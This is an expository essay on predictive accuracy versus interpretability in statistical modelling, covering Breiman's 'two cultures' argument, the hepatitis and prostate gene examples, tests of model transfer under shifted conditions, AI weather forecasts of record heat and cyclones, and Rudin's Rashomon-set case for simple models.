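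His comparison of prediction with attribution uses an idealized gene study. Suppose that N₀ genes have nothing to do with a disease and N₁ genes are active, meaning that their average activity differs between patients and healthy people by the same modest amount. An analyst classifies a new person by adding up the evidence from many genes. The active genes all shift the total in the right direction, so the signal grows in proportion to N₁. The inactive genes shift it up or down at random and partly cancel out, so the noise grows only in proportion to √N₀. Accurate prediction is therefore possible if N₁ is at least of the order of √N₀.

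Attribution requires the number of active genes, N₁, to be of the order of the number of inactive genes, N₀, because each active gene must be identified individually. Suppose an analyst computes a standardized difference z for every gene, which averages 0 for inactive genes and 2 for active ones, and reports each gene with z above 3. With 10,000 inactive and 100 active genes, the list will contain about 16 active genes and 13 or 14 inactive ones. With a million inactive and 1,000 active genes, N₁ has grown in proportion to √N₀, so prediction is still possible, but the list now contains about 159 active genes and 1,350 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 5 would remove nearly all the inactive genes, but it would find only one or two of the 1,000 active ones.

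The prostate data also show the reverse pattern. Efron fitted the lasso, a regression method that gives most inputs a coefficient of exactly zero and keeps the strongest. It made 13 errors on the random test set, where the forest had made one. But when he applied it to all 102 men, it picked out genes whose activity differed clearly between patients and healthy men.

### When a false model predicts better

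A comparison of prediction errors can even favour a model that leaves out a real cause. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the standard formula for the expected squared error on a new case:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter of outcomes around their true average, which no model can remove. Bias is the average error over repeated samples that arises because the model has the wrong form. Variance measures how much the fitted prediction changes from sample to sample. Someone who wants to explain a phenomenon tries above all to avoid bias, while someone who wants to predict it can accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

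Suppose that the true model is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ², and that an analyst has n cases. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that the new cases have the same inputs as the old ones. Each coefficient that the analyst estimates then adds σ²/n to the average squared error, so the true model has an expected error of σ² + 2σ²/n. Dropping x₂ saves σ²/n but introduces bias, because x₁ can stand in for x₂ only to the extent that the two go together. Let S be the sum of squares that remains when x₂ is regressed on x₁. The average squared bias is β₂²S/n, so the false model predicts better whenever

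β₂²S < σ², or equivalently |β₂| < σ/√S

The right-hand side, σ/√S, is the standard error of the estimate of β₂ in the true model. Leaving out a real influence therefore improves the predictions whenever its coefficient is smaller than that standard error. Shmueli gives the corresponding condition for several omitted inputs. That condition is most likely to hold when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the inputs are highly correlated.

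For example, suppose mathematics grades depend on study time and attendance, which each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The coefficient for attendance is 0.5 and the noise variance is 16. With 50 pupils, S is 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5, so β₂²S is about 2.4, well below the noise variance. The expected squared error is 16.64 for the true model and 16.37 for the model without attendance. The true model predicts better only with at least 337 pupils.

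An analyst who chose between the models by their prediction error would probably conclude that attendance doesn't matter. This would do no harm as long as attendance and study time stayed correlated. But suppose a school makes attendance compulsory and raises it by two standard deviations, while study time stays the same. If the coefficient is causal, grades would rise by one point, but the model without attendance would predict no change. This error is larger than the small gain in accuracy that the model had under the old conditions.

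### Whether readable models transfer better

None of this shows that models with readable parameters cope better with new conditions. Efron's paper gives direct evidence from only one example, the logistic regression for very sick newborns. Its error was 20% in cross-validation on the first year's 812 babies and 22% on 246 babies from a second year. This is a much smaller deterioration than in the prostate study, but the comparison is weak because the two examples differ in the disease, the number of inputs (11 against 6,033) and the change in conditions. A random forest had an error of 17% on the first year's newborns, but Efron does not report its error in the second year. He also does not report the lasso's error when the prostate data are divided by patient number. Either figure would have been more informative than a comparison across diseases.

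He suggests that combinations of many weak inputs may be less durable than the few strong inputs of a traditional regression, but calls this only a reasonable conjecture.

The coefficients also changed more than the error did. When Efron refitted the regression to the second year's data, the coefficient for body weight went from −0.49 to −0.19, so one standard deviation of extra weight multiplied the odds of death by 0.83 instead of 0.61. The coefficient for "resp" rose from 0.78 to 1.13. With only 246 babies in the second year, chance could account for changes of this size, so the effects themselves may not have changed. But the nearly constant error does not show that they were stable, because a model can predict well even when its coefficients are poorly estimated.

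Xie and Zheng (2020), in *Homeostasis phenomenon in predictive inference when using a wrong learning model*, used simulations with a known true model to test how prediction transfers to data with a different distribution. Their outcome follows y = −1 + 2z + 2w + noise, and each analysis uses 300 cases to produce a 95% prediction interval for a new one. The intervals come from conformal prediction, which bases their width on the model's errors on cases left out of the fitting. In the shifted scenario, z and w are both higher by 2 on average and more strongly correlated, but the formula for y is the same.

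| Fitted model | Coverage, similar cases | Coverage, shifted cases | Interval length, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| z and w (the true form) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 4.4 |
| z only | 96% | 81% | 7.0 |
| z² only | 98% | 34.5% | 11.7 |
| No inputs | 98% | 33% | 12.1 |

When new cases resemble the original ones, even a badly wrong model gives valid intervals, because its errors on the left-out cases make the intervals wide enough to cover its errors on new ones. The intervals can't be relied on when the inputs shift. In the original data, w rises by half a unit for each unit of z, so the model with z alone has a slope of about 3 instead of 2. At z = 2 and w = 2, it predicts 5, while the true average is 7.

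These results support the critics' warning about random test sets, but they do not support readable models in general. All four models in the table are simple regressions with readable coefficients, and only the one with the correct form succeeded. A scientist cannot look up the correct form as Xie and Zheng could, and if the form is wrong, a parameter with a clear interpretation gives false confidence about new conditions.

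In a second simulation, the true model was a small neural network. Prediction intervals from networks with 20 and 100 layers covered 99% of similar cases but only about 70% of shifted ones, hardly more than those from a model with no inputs (68.5%). A network with the correct small structure, fitted with standard software, covered 98.5% of the shifted cases. When Xie and Zheng fitted the same network with more careful optimization, it still covered 95.5%, with intervals half as long. The evidence against deep networks is limited because each had only 300 training cases and the simulation used only ten training sets. The simulation does show that a network can transfer well to shifted cases when its form is right and its parameters are well estimated.

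Yu and Barter object more generally that the "truth" in traditional regressions is rarely tested. The formulas seldom come from verifiable knowledge of the subject, and analysts often defend them by their predictive accuracy, the same evidence people offer for a black box. A regression that predicts badly is also unlikely to have captured any underlying truth. This objection applies to Laura's line for the school grades, because no theory of learning implies a slope of 0.77. It has less force against the law of radioactive decay, which follows from a simple process and has held up in many laboratories.

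If a black-box model has predicted accurately in ten hospitals that contributed no training data, there is some reason to expect it to do so in an eleventh, whatever its weights represent. The premise that an uninterpretable model gives no reason to expect transfer is therefore too strong. However, we would still lack an account of which changes would make the model fail.

### Extreme weather as a test

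Weather forecasting allows a closer comparison because physical models and neural networks forecast the same events. Physical models solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere, while the networks learn from decades of past weather. Forecasts a few days ahead resemble Cox's flood example more than his X-ray question, but extreme events partly test how well the networks predict under changed conditions, because the training data contain few such events.

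The most direct test of whether a model can predict extreme events is to leave them out of its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers trained a weather network without the strongest tropical cyclones. The network could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class, and the researchers concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms.

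In a 2026 global evaluation, Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks underestimated the frequency and intensity of record-breaking heat compared with physical models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Most of the networks were trained to minimize squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, minimizes the expected error. If there is a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, the best forecast by this measure is 35.8 °C, even for a forecaster who knows the chances exactly. A single run of a physical model follows one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 40 °C.

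Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They defined a record as a 2022 land temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the leading European physical ensemble. For two networks, GenCast and FGN, the figure was 9–21%. The networks also gave more accurate probabilities of a record.

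A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records that the physical ensemble missed to 9–16%, about the same as for the networks. Three days ahead, however, the corrected ensemble predicted nearly 40% more records than occurred, while the networks' totals were within about 6% of the actual number. So the networks did better overall, and did so on events that critics had expected them to fail on. But a record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, so these events were not necessarily outside the range of the training data. The networks also started from a physical forecasting system's estimates of the current weather.

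Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 cyclones. In its 2025 track comparison, FGN gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both networks reproduced the way winds strengthen as pressure falls, but they tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values on average.

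The weak winds may come from the training data. Both networks learned mainly from a reconstruction of past weather that itself underestimates cyclone winds, and further training on more recent operational data did not remove the bias.

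## Breiman's argument for putting predictive accuracy first

Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that predictive accuracy is the best available check on what we infer about nature from a model, although a low prediction error can mislead. He also argued that statisticians went wrong because they rarely used this check.

Breiman left a career in probability theory and worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the statistics department at Berkeley. One of his consulting projects was to predict whether a chemical compound contains chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 of them as a test set. Standard methods were hard to adapt because the spectra varied in length, so he built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions that drew on chemical knowledge. The tree was right for 95% of compounds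 in each group, those with chlorine and those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

### The two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs x into an outcome y. In what he called the data modelling culture, analysts assume a particular random process inside the box, such as a linear or logistic regression. They estimate its parameters and use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the data are compatible with the model. In the algorithmic modelling culture, analysts treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that predicts y from x, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

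Researchers still sort methods in much this way. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning in science, classes linear and logistic regression as tools for inference, and neural networks and boosting as tools for prediction. But the boundary is not sharp. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, point out that "y equals an unknown function of x plus noise" is itself a data model, and that Breiman often wrote "data model" when he meant one with a fixed formula and a few parameters. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, adds that algorithmic modelling combines two separate things, using algorithms to analyse data and using prediction to assess the results. An analyst can also test a linear regression on new cases, as Breiman did.

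### The argument

Breiman's argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism. They are true of nature only if the model resembles nature closely enough.
2. When there are more than a few inputs, goodness-of-fit tests rarely detect a wrong model.
3. Several models can therefore fit equally well and still give different accounts of which inputs matter.
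4. Accuracy on new cases measures how well a model imitates nature.
5. So the more accurate model is the better source of information about nature, even if nobody can read it.

Breiman wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." He recommended finding the most accurate predictor and then trying to understand it. This advice favours black boxes only if they predict better than interpretable models. Breiman thought they generally do, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they do not for most noisy data.

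### Conclusions from false models

To show the danger of trusting a model, Breiman described a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician regressed salaries on sex and about 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for sex was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the significance calculation assumes that salaries follow a weighted sum of these variables plus random noise. If pay instead rises steeply only for people with very many publications, and most of these people are men, a straight line for publications will predict salaries that are too low for them. The coefficient for sex could then absorb part of the error.

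Cox replied that Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature. He granted that analysts in a hurry apply default models mechanically, but suspected that poor data and study design limit conclusions more often than ineffective analysis does. Breiman answered that mechanical analysis is the mainstream by headcount, since the people who do it outnumber other analysts by at least 100 to 1. He suggested counting licences for standard statistical software. But the number of licences doesn't measure how badly people use the software. And if the problem is careless modelling, more careful modelling is as natural a remedy as a black box.

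Kass objects that Breiman held models to an "unrealizable standard" by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms. Statisticians generally treat a model as an approximation for a particular purpose, and the practical response to its flaws is to find out how much they affect the answer. Kass's example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of the *Federalist*, 85 essays supporting the United States Constitution that appeared under a shared pseudonym. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them.

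Mosteller and Wallace counted 165 selected words and used 70 essays of agreed authorship to estimate how often each man used each word. They modelled the counts as random draws, with each author's rates of use independent from one word to the next. Writers don't choose words that way, but the evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten of the disputed essays and strongly for the other two. Mosteller and Wallace then tested this result by checking whether a few words had too much influence, whether correlations between words mattered, and whether simpler methods gave the same answer.

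A conclusion can hold even if the model is false, but the analyst has to show that it does. This case is closer to Breiman's approach than Kass suggests, because assigning an essay to an author is a prediction, and an analyst can test the method on essays whose author is known. The salary study can't be checked this way, because no record shows what a woman would have earned as a man.

### Models that pass the same tests

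Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and controlled how far the true relationship departed from a weighted sum. Standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the linear model until the departure was extreme. He also cited theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker showing that such tests have little power unless the analyst specifies what kind of departure to look for.

With seven inputs, for example, a linear model could be missing any of 28 second-order terms: seven squares and 21 products of two inputs. Suppose exactly one of them belongs in the model, and a test for that term alone would detect it 80% of the time. A test for all 28 at once, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, would detect it only about a quarter of the time, because it must also allow for chance variation in the 27 irrelevant terms. Plots of the model's errors do not solve the problem. Breiman reports that William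 Cleveland, a pioneer of such plots, admitted in 1993 that they could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

Tests that reject so few models leave many to choose from. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and Breiman reported that there are usually many five-input regressions with an error within 1% of the lowest. In his illustration, two such regressions share only one of their five inputs. He named this the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. Researchers now call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set.

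Breiman himself showed that black boxes have the same problem. He fitted a small neural network 100 times to the same data, which had only three inputs, and changed only the random starting weights. He found 32 different solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. We cannot use predictive accuracy to choose between models that predict equally well, so the third premise is a reason not to draw conclusions from any single model, whether or not it is readable.

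Breiman's remedy was to combine many models, as a random forest does, and find which inputs the whole collection relies on. Bruce Hoadley, who developed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, doubted that this would establish which inputs are important. In his experience, analysts can nearly always match the accuracy of an existing model by using other inputs. So for any input that is important in one black box, there should be an equally accurate black box that omits it. Efron later provided a clear example with the prostate data, where forests still predicted well after he removed the 348 genes they had used.

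### The hepatitis example

Breiman's main evidence that a more accurate model gives better information comes from 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died. The data contain 19 variables, such as age, symptoms and blood tests. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of the patients. Breiman fitted a logistic regression to all 19 variables 100 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the patients as a test set. Its average error was 17.4%, while a random forest had an error of 12.3%.

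The two models also differed in which variables ranked as most important. For the regression, Breiman divided each coefficient by its standard error, a common way of ranking inputs, and variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. A regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

For the forest he used a different measure. He took the patients left out of each tree's resample, shuffled the values of one variable among them, ran them through the tree again and counted the additional errors. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 added the most errors. A forest using either variable alone had an error of 14.3%, and a forest using both did no better. He concluded that each variable carries nearly all the predictive information and that either can replace the other.

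Breiman refers to the variables only by number, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988) lists their names. If his numbering follows that list without the outcome, variable 7 is loss of appetite and 11 is spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin. Variable 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. It makes medical sense that ascites and albumin carry similar information, because a failing liver makes less albumin and the shortage helps fluid to collect in the abdomen.

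Breiman used this result to explain why an earlier selection of variables had looked unreliable. Peter Gregory of Stanford had selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as important. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the patients and found that none of the four was chosen in more than 60% of them. They concluded that nobody should take Gregory's selection too seriously. Breiman replied that variables 12 and 17 can substitute for each other in a model, so each is chosen less often than its importance warrants.

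Efron replied that at least one of variables 12 and 17 appeared in 60% of the resamples, but variable 19 appeared in 59% by itself. In the same numbering, variable 19 is histology, the examination of liver tissue. By this measure, 12 and 17 together look only about as important as histology, which did not stand out in Breiman's forest. Efron asked in what sense any of these variables is "important", and Breiman agreed that the word still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

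### What happens with one variable

Breiman also fitted separate logistic regressions to variables 12 and 17. The results make it much less clear that the readable model was the problem.

| Model | Error | Patients misclassified, out of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that everyone survives | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
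| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest, variable 12 or variable 17 | 14.3% | 22 |

The regression on variable 12 alone predicts better than the regression on all 19 variables. The larger regression could have reproduced the smaller one by setting the other 18 coefficients to zero. It did worse because it had to estimate 19 coefficients and an intercept from data with only 32 deaths, and some of the estimates reflected chance features of the training set. Breiman quotes Diaconis and Efron, who had warned that it was unwise to fit 19 variables to 155 patients.

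Missing data may have added to the problem. According to the data's description file, *Hepatitis Domain* (1988), 67 patients have no value for a blood-clotting test, while only five have none for ascites. Breiman does not say how he filled in the missing values.

Efron warned in his comment that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into optimizing "the dull old standard" than the new method. That applies here. A fairer test would have compared the forest with a regression that penalized large coefficients, or one whose variables the analyst chose within each training set.

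The result for variable 12 is not a perfectly fair test either. Breiman knew to try that variable because the forest, fitted to all the patients, had identified it as important. Someone with only the 19 coefficients would not have found it. Shuffling the variables in the regression did not bring it into the top three, and neither did deleting the competing variable 17. But Gregory's four variables already included number 12, and Breiman assumed that Gregory had found them partly with logistic regression. A readable method could therefore find the variable, although the coefficients from the full regression did not reveal it.

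The forest still has the lowest error, misclassifying 19 patients against 24 for the one-variable regression, but a difference of five patients is weak evidence. Even if the forest was right about every patient the regression got right and about five more, the p-value for the difference would be 0.06. It would be higher if each model was right about some patients the other got wrong. Repeating the random division 100 times does not remove this uncertainty, because every division uses the same 155 people. Eloyan and Rose (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, note that Breiman compares error rates without any measure of their uncertainty, and that this is still common.

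Efron and Gong (1983) had shown how unreliable such estimates can be in very small samples. In simulations with 14 training cases, cross-validation estimated the error correctly on average but poorly for any particular prediction rule.

The forest's ranking of variables is also open to doubt. Shuffling albumin among the patients creates combinations that rarely occur in real patients, such as severe ascites with normal albumin. The importance measure then depends partly on how the forest extrapolates to such cases. Mentch and Hooker found that this measure tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs, and variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated. They recommend refitting the model without the variable and comparing the accuracy. But variables 12 and 17 might each look unimportant in that comparison, because the refitted forest could use the other one. Breiman's one-variable forests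 are better evidence, since they show directly that each of the two variables predicts survival. They do not show that the other 17 variables add nothing, since the forest with all 19 did slightly better.

### Does better prediction mean better information?

Breiman treated predictive accuracy as a measure of how closely a model resembles nature because one can put the same case into nature's box and the model's box and compare the outputs. In his reply to Efron, he added that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can have in the variables it identifies as important, and that a model barely better than guessing deserves little faith.

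A model can be informative even when it predicts no better than guessing. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20,000 patients to a drug and 20,000 to a placebo, and that 9% die on the drug and 10% on the placebo. The best forecast for every patient is survival, whichever treatment they received, so knowing the treatment leaves the error rate at 9.5%. Yet the drug group has 200 fewer deaths, and the difference in death rates is more than three times its standard error. This information is reliable because the researchers assigned the treatment at random and studied many patients, which supports Cox's view that the design of a study often matters more than the choice of model.

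Predictions can also improve without additional information. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, simulated 100 cases with five inputs that all affected the outcome, but so weakly that the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal. They fitted a collection of trees, and its test error fell when they added columns of random numbers to the inputs. With about 25 of these columns, the trees predicted better than the best random forest fitted to the original five inputs. The random columns sometimes replace real inputs in the trees, so the collection relies less on each real input and responds less to chance patterns. When the signal was stronger, the same columns made predictions worse.

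An analyst who judged importance by the gain in accuracy would conclude that the random columns matter. They do improve the predictions, but they contain no information about how the outcome arises. Mentch and Hooker conclude that predictive accuracy is a property of the algorithm and "not necessarily indicative of real-world processes". Shmueli's result about omitted causes supports the same conclusion, because leaving a real influence out of a regression can also improve its predictions.

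A weaker version of Breiman's claim is consistent with these examples. If a model predicts clearly worse than another on the same cases, it has missed a pattern in the data or fitted chance patterns, and the analyst should find out which before interpreting its coefficients. In the hepatitis data, the forest's lower error was a good reason to distrust the 19-variable regression, but not to give up regression.

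### Questions that accuracy cannot answer

Cox wrote that he would start with "an issue, a question or a scientific hypothesis", whereas Breiman started with data. Breiman replied that he had never worked on a project without an objective, and that predicting future events should count as one. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Richard Olshen, who wrote a book on decision trees with Breiman and two others, prefers Cox's starting point. But he agrees with Breiman about survival studies, where he thinks predicting what will happen to the next patient matters far more than testing hypotheses about past patients.

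Efron thought prediction is only occasionally enough. A post office can use any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but Gregory wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis as well as predict. "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes," Efron wrote, and to build better ones once we understand how they work. Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's theory, but physicists accept it and extract what information they can.

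This comparison conflates being hard to solve with being hard to interpret. The equations of general relativity are hard to solve, but physicists know what the terms represent, and G still measures the strength of gravity. The thousands of yes-or-no questions in a random forest have no such interpretation, even though the model is easy to run. The history of physics is a good reason to accept complicated models, but it does not show that scientists can do without meaningful ones.

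Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, argues in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that both of Breiman's cultures describe data. His objection applies to regressions as well as forests. A regression could be given a causal interpretation, but neither culture's measure of fit can show that the interpretation is right. To say what an intervention would do, a scientist needs experimental data or assumptions about what an experiment would show.

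Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of hepatitis patients with ascites (fluid in the abdomen) die, compared with 10% of those without it. Draining the fluid might reduce the risk to 10% if the fluid itself kills people, but might leave it at 60% if a failing liver causes both the fluid and the deaths. A model that predicts death from ascites has the same error in either case, however many patients are in the test set. The coefficient in a logistic regression is also the same, even though a doctor can interpret it.

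Pearl still thinks Breiman was right to separate fitting the data from interpreting them. Once researchers have used a causal model to determine what to estimate and how to remove bias, Pearl would leave the prediction to algorithms that nobody can interpret.

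## Whether interpretable models predict less accurately

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replies that the conflict disappears for most tables of data with noisy outcomes. The two had different simple models in mind, and whether a simple model predicts less accurately also depends on how much data the analyst has.

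### What the trade-off is

Suppose an analyst would consider any model in a large class, and that people can read only some of these models. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a model f on new cases. Every readable model also belongs to the large class, so

lowest L among readable models ≥ lowest L in the whole class

The gap between the two sides is the price of readability with unlimited data. It may be zero, but it cannot be negative.

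With limited data, the analyst cannot identify either of these best models and has to use a fitted one. For squared error, the expected loss then has three parts, which roughly correspond to the noise, squared bias and variance in Shmueli's formula:

expected error = noise + approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is how far even the best model in a class is from the true average outcome. Estimation error is the extra error from having to estimate that model from a sample. A class of interpretable models usually has more approximation error and less estimation error than a class of black-box models. A fitted interpretable model can therefore predict more accurately than a fitted black box if its lower estimation error outweighs its higher approximation error.

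An invented example shows how the number of cases can determine which model predicts better. Suppose the noise variance is 9. The best possible GAM omits an interaction, so its mean squared error around the true average is 0.3, while the best possible neural network matches the true average exactly. Fitting the GAM amounts to estimating 20 quantities, and fitting the network amounts to estimating 100. Each estimated quantity adds the noise variance divided by the number of cases to the mean squared error.

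| Cases | GAM (noise + approximation + estimation) | Network (noise + approximation + estimation) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 + 0.30 + 0.36 = 9.66 | 9 + 0 + 1.80 = 10.80 |
| 2,400 | 9 + 0.30 + 0.075 = 9.375 | 9 + 0 + 0.375 = 9.375 |
| 10,000 | 9 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 9.32 | 9 + 0 + 0.09 = 9.09 |
| Unlimited | 9.30 | 9.00 |

With a noise variance of 36 instead of 9, each estimated quantity would add four times as much to the prediction error, and the network would need 9,600 cases instead of 2,400 to match the GAM's accuracy. The network's eventual advantage would also shrink from about 3% of the GAM's error to less than 1%.

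### Models that fit on an index card

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A sparse GAM fits because it has only a few inputs, each with its own curve. A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk. A hypothetical scorecard for hospital readmission gives two points for an emergency admission in the past year, one for being over 75 and one for living alone, which a nurse could add up without a computer.

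Decision trees can also be small enough to read, but their accuracy depends on how the software builds them. Breiman's own program, CART, adds one yes-or-no question at a time, choosing each for its immediate benefit, and later prunes the tree, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose that patients fall ill if they take exactly one of two drugs, and that equal numbers take neither, both, only the first and only the second. Knowing whether a patient took one of the drugs does not help predict illness, so asking about either drug first has no immediate benefit. A program that searches all trees with two levels of questions would find one that predicts perfectly.

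According to Rudin, such searches now take seconds or minutes even for large datasets. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Rudin objects that the B reflects trees built by CART, which may not have been the most accurate trees of their size. She also thinks linear regression is too restrictive to represent simple models in general. For example, the risk that someone released from prison will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a GAM can fit but a straight line can't.

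Some experts had already found that simple models can predict as well as complex ones. Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's essay, reported that a large scorecard at Fair, Isaac slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman regarded this as an exception. Rudin found that boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression at predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Her team could also discuss the regression model with power engineers, whose comments helped them correct the data and improve the predictions.

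### The argument from noise

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, tried to explain why this happens so often. They define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class whose training loss satisfies

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

where the analyst chooses the margin θ. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole class that belongs to the set.

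As Rudin restates it, the argument runs as follows:

1. When outcomes are noisy, many models in a flexible class predict about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. Simple models can approximate complex ones, so there is usually a simple model close to any given complex one.
3. A large Rashomon set therefore probably contains a simple model, which predicts about as well as the best black box.

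Semenova, Rudin and Parr illustrate the idea with a random draw. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of them are simple, and these are a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one simple model is good is above 99%. They call the example artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random.

### Does noise make the set larger?

A short calculation supports the claim for one kind of noise. Suppose each yes-or-no outcome is reversed at random with probability ρ. A model with error rate e then has an error rate of (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ, so the difference between any two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If a fifth of the outcomes are reversed, error rates of 10% and 12% become 26% and 27.2%, and the gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1.2. With a margin of 1.5 percentage points, this brings the weaker model into the Rashomon set.

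Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, added noise to 12 datasets by reversing up to 25% of the outcomes. On average, this increased the number of near-best decision trees with up to four levels of questions. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the number of near-best models is mostly experimental.

They also describe a less direct route. Noise makes complex models fit chance features of the sample, and the analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class. A larger fraction of that class is then close to its best member, which they confirmed on 19 datasets. But a larger fraction of a smaller class can still be fewer models, and these models are only close to the best simple one. The evidence that simple models match complex ones is the analyst's cross-validation, in which the simpler class predicted at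 least as well.

This route depends on estimation error, so it weakens as the number of cases grows. Rudin and her collaborators argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that noise would force an analyst to simplify even if a complex process had generated the data. That is true of the invented example with 500 cases, but with 10,000 cases the analyst should choose the network.

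### Do simple models approximate complex ones?

If two models' predictions never differ by more than δ, and the loss changes by at most K for each unit of change in a prediction, their losses differ by at most Kδ. A simple model whose predictions are always within δ of the best complex model's therefore belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is no larger than θ, with or without noise. So the argument depends mostly on the assumption that such a simple model exists, which is already close to the conclusion.

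Even a large Rashomon set may contain no model of a given interpretable type, because models of that type may not be spread evenly among all possible models. Models without interactions, for example, are not. If illness depends on taking exactly one of two drugs, every accurate model must include that interaction, so no GAM with only separate curves will be close to any accurate model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite supporting results from approximation theory, but these results also show how demanding the assumption can be. One result concerns approximating a smooth function of d inputs by dividing the input space into N regions and predicting a constant in each, as a decision tree does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many regions with one input, but 1,024 times as many with ten. A small tree is therefore guaranteed to approximate the function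 closely only if few inputs matter or the function has some other simple structure. Many real problems may have such structure, but the theorem does not show that they do.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr say that most of their conditions are hard to check and one is unverifiable. As an indirect check, they suggest comparing very different methods, such as boosting, neural networks and logistic regression. If all of them predict about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin wrote with five colleagues, recommends the same check. It is most useful when one of the methods is fairly simple, because several black boxes could predict equally well by all using the same complicated interaction.

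They also examined decision trees and polynomial regressions of increasing complexity on 52 public datasets. In every dataset, the training error of the best model fell as complexity increased and then levelled off. This shows that very large trees and high-degree polynomials often add little, but it does not rule out that other kinds of model would add more.

A simple model in the Rashomon set may still be slightly less accurate than the best model. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. For a lender that decides a million applications, one percentage point of extra error means 10,000 more mistakes.

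### Tasks with little noise

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they commit another crime because only one finds a job. But in image recognition, a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the absence of noise.

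The lack of a good simple approximation is probably just as important. A single pixel's brightness is almost useless for telling whether a picture contains a chair, because its contribution depends on the pixels around it. A GAM that added up one curve per pixel would predict poorly no matter how many pictures were used to fit it.

Whether a problem is noisy also depends on which inputs researchers record. Survival after an operation may be very hard to predict from age and blood pressure, but easier from scans and continuous heart recordings. Adding those inputs reduces the noise but also makes the pattern harder to capture with a simple model.

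### GAMs and neural networks in published studies

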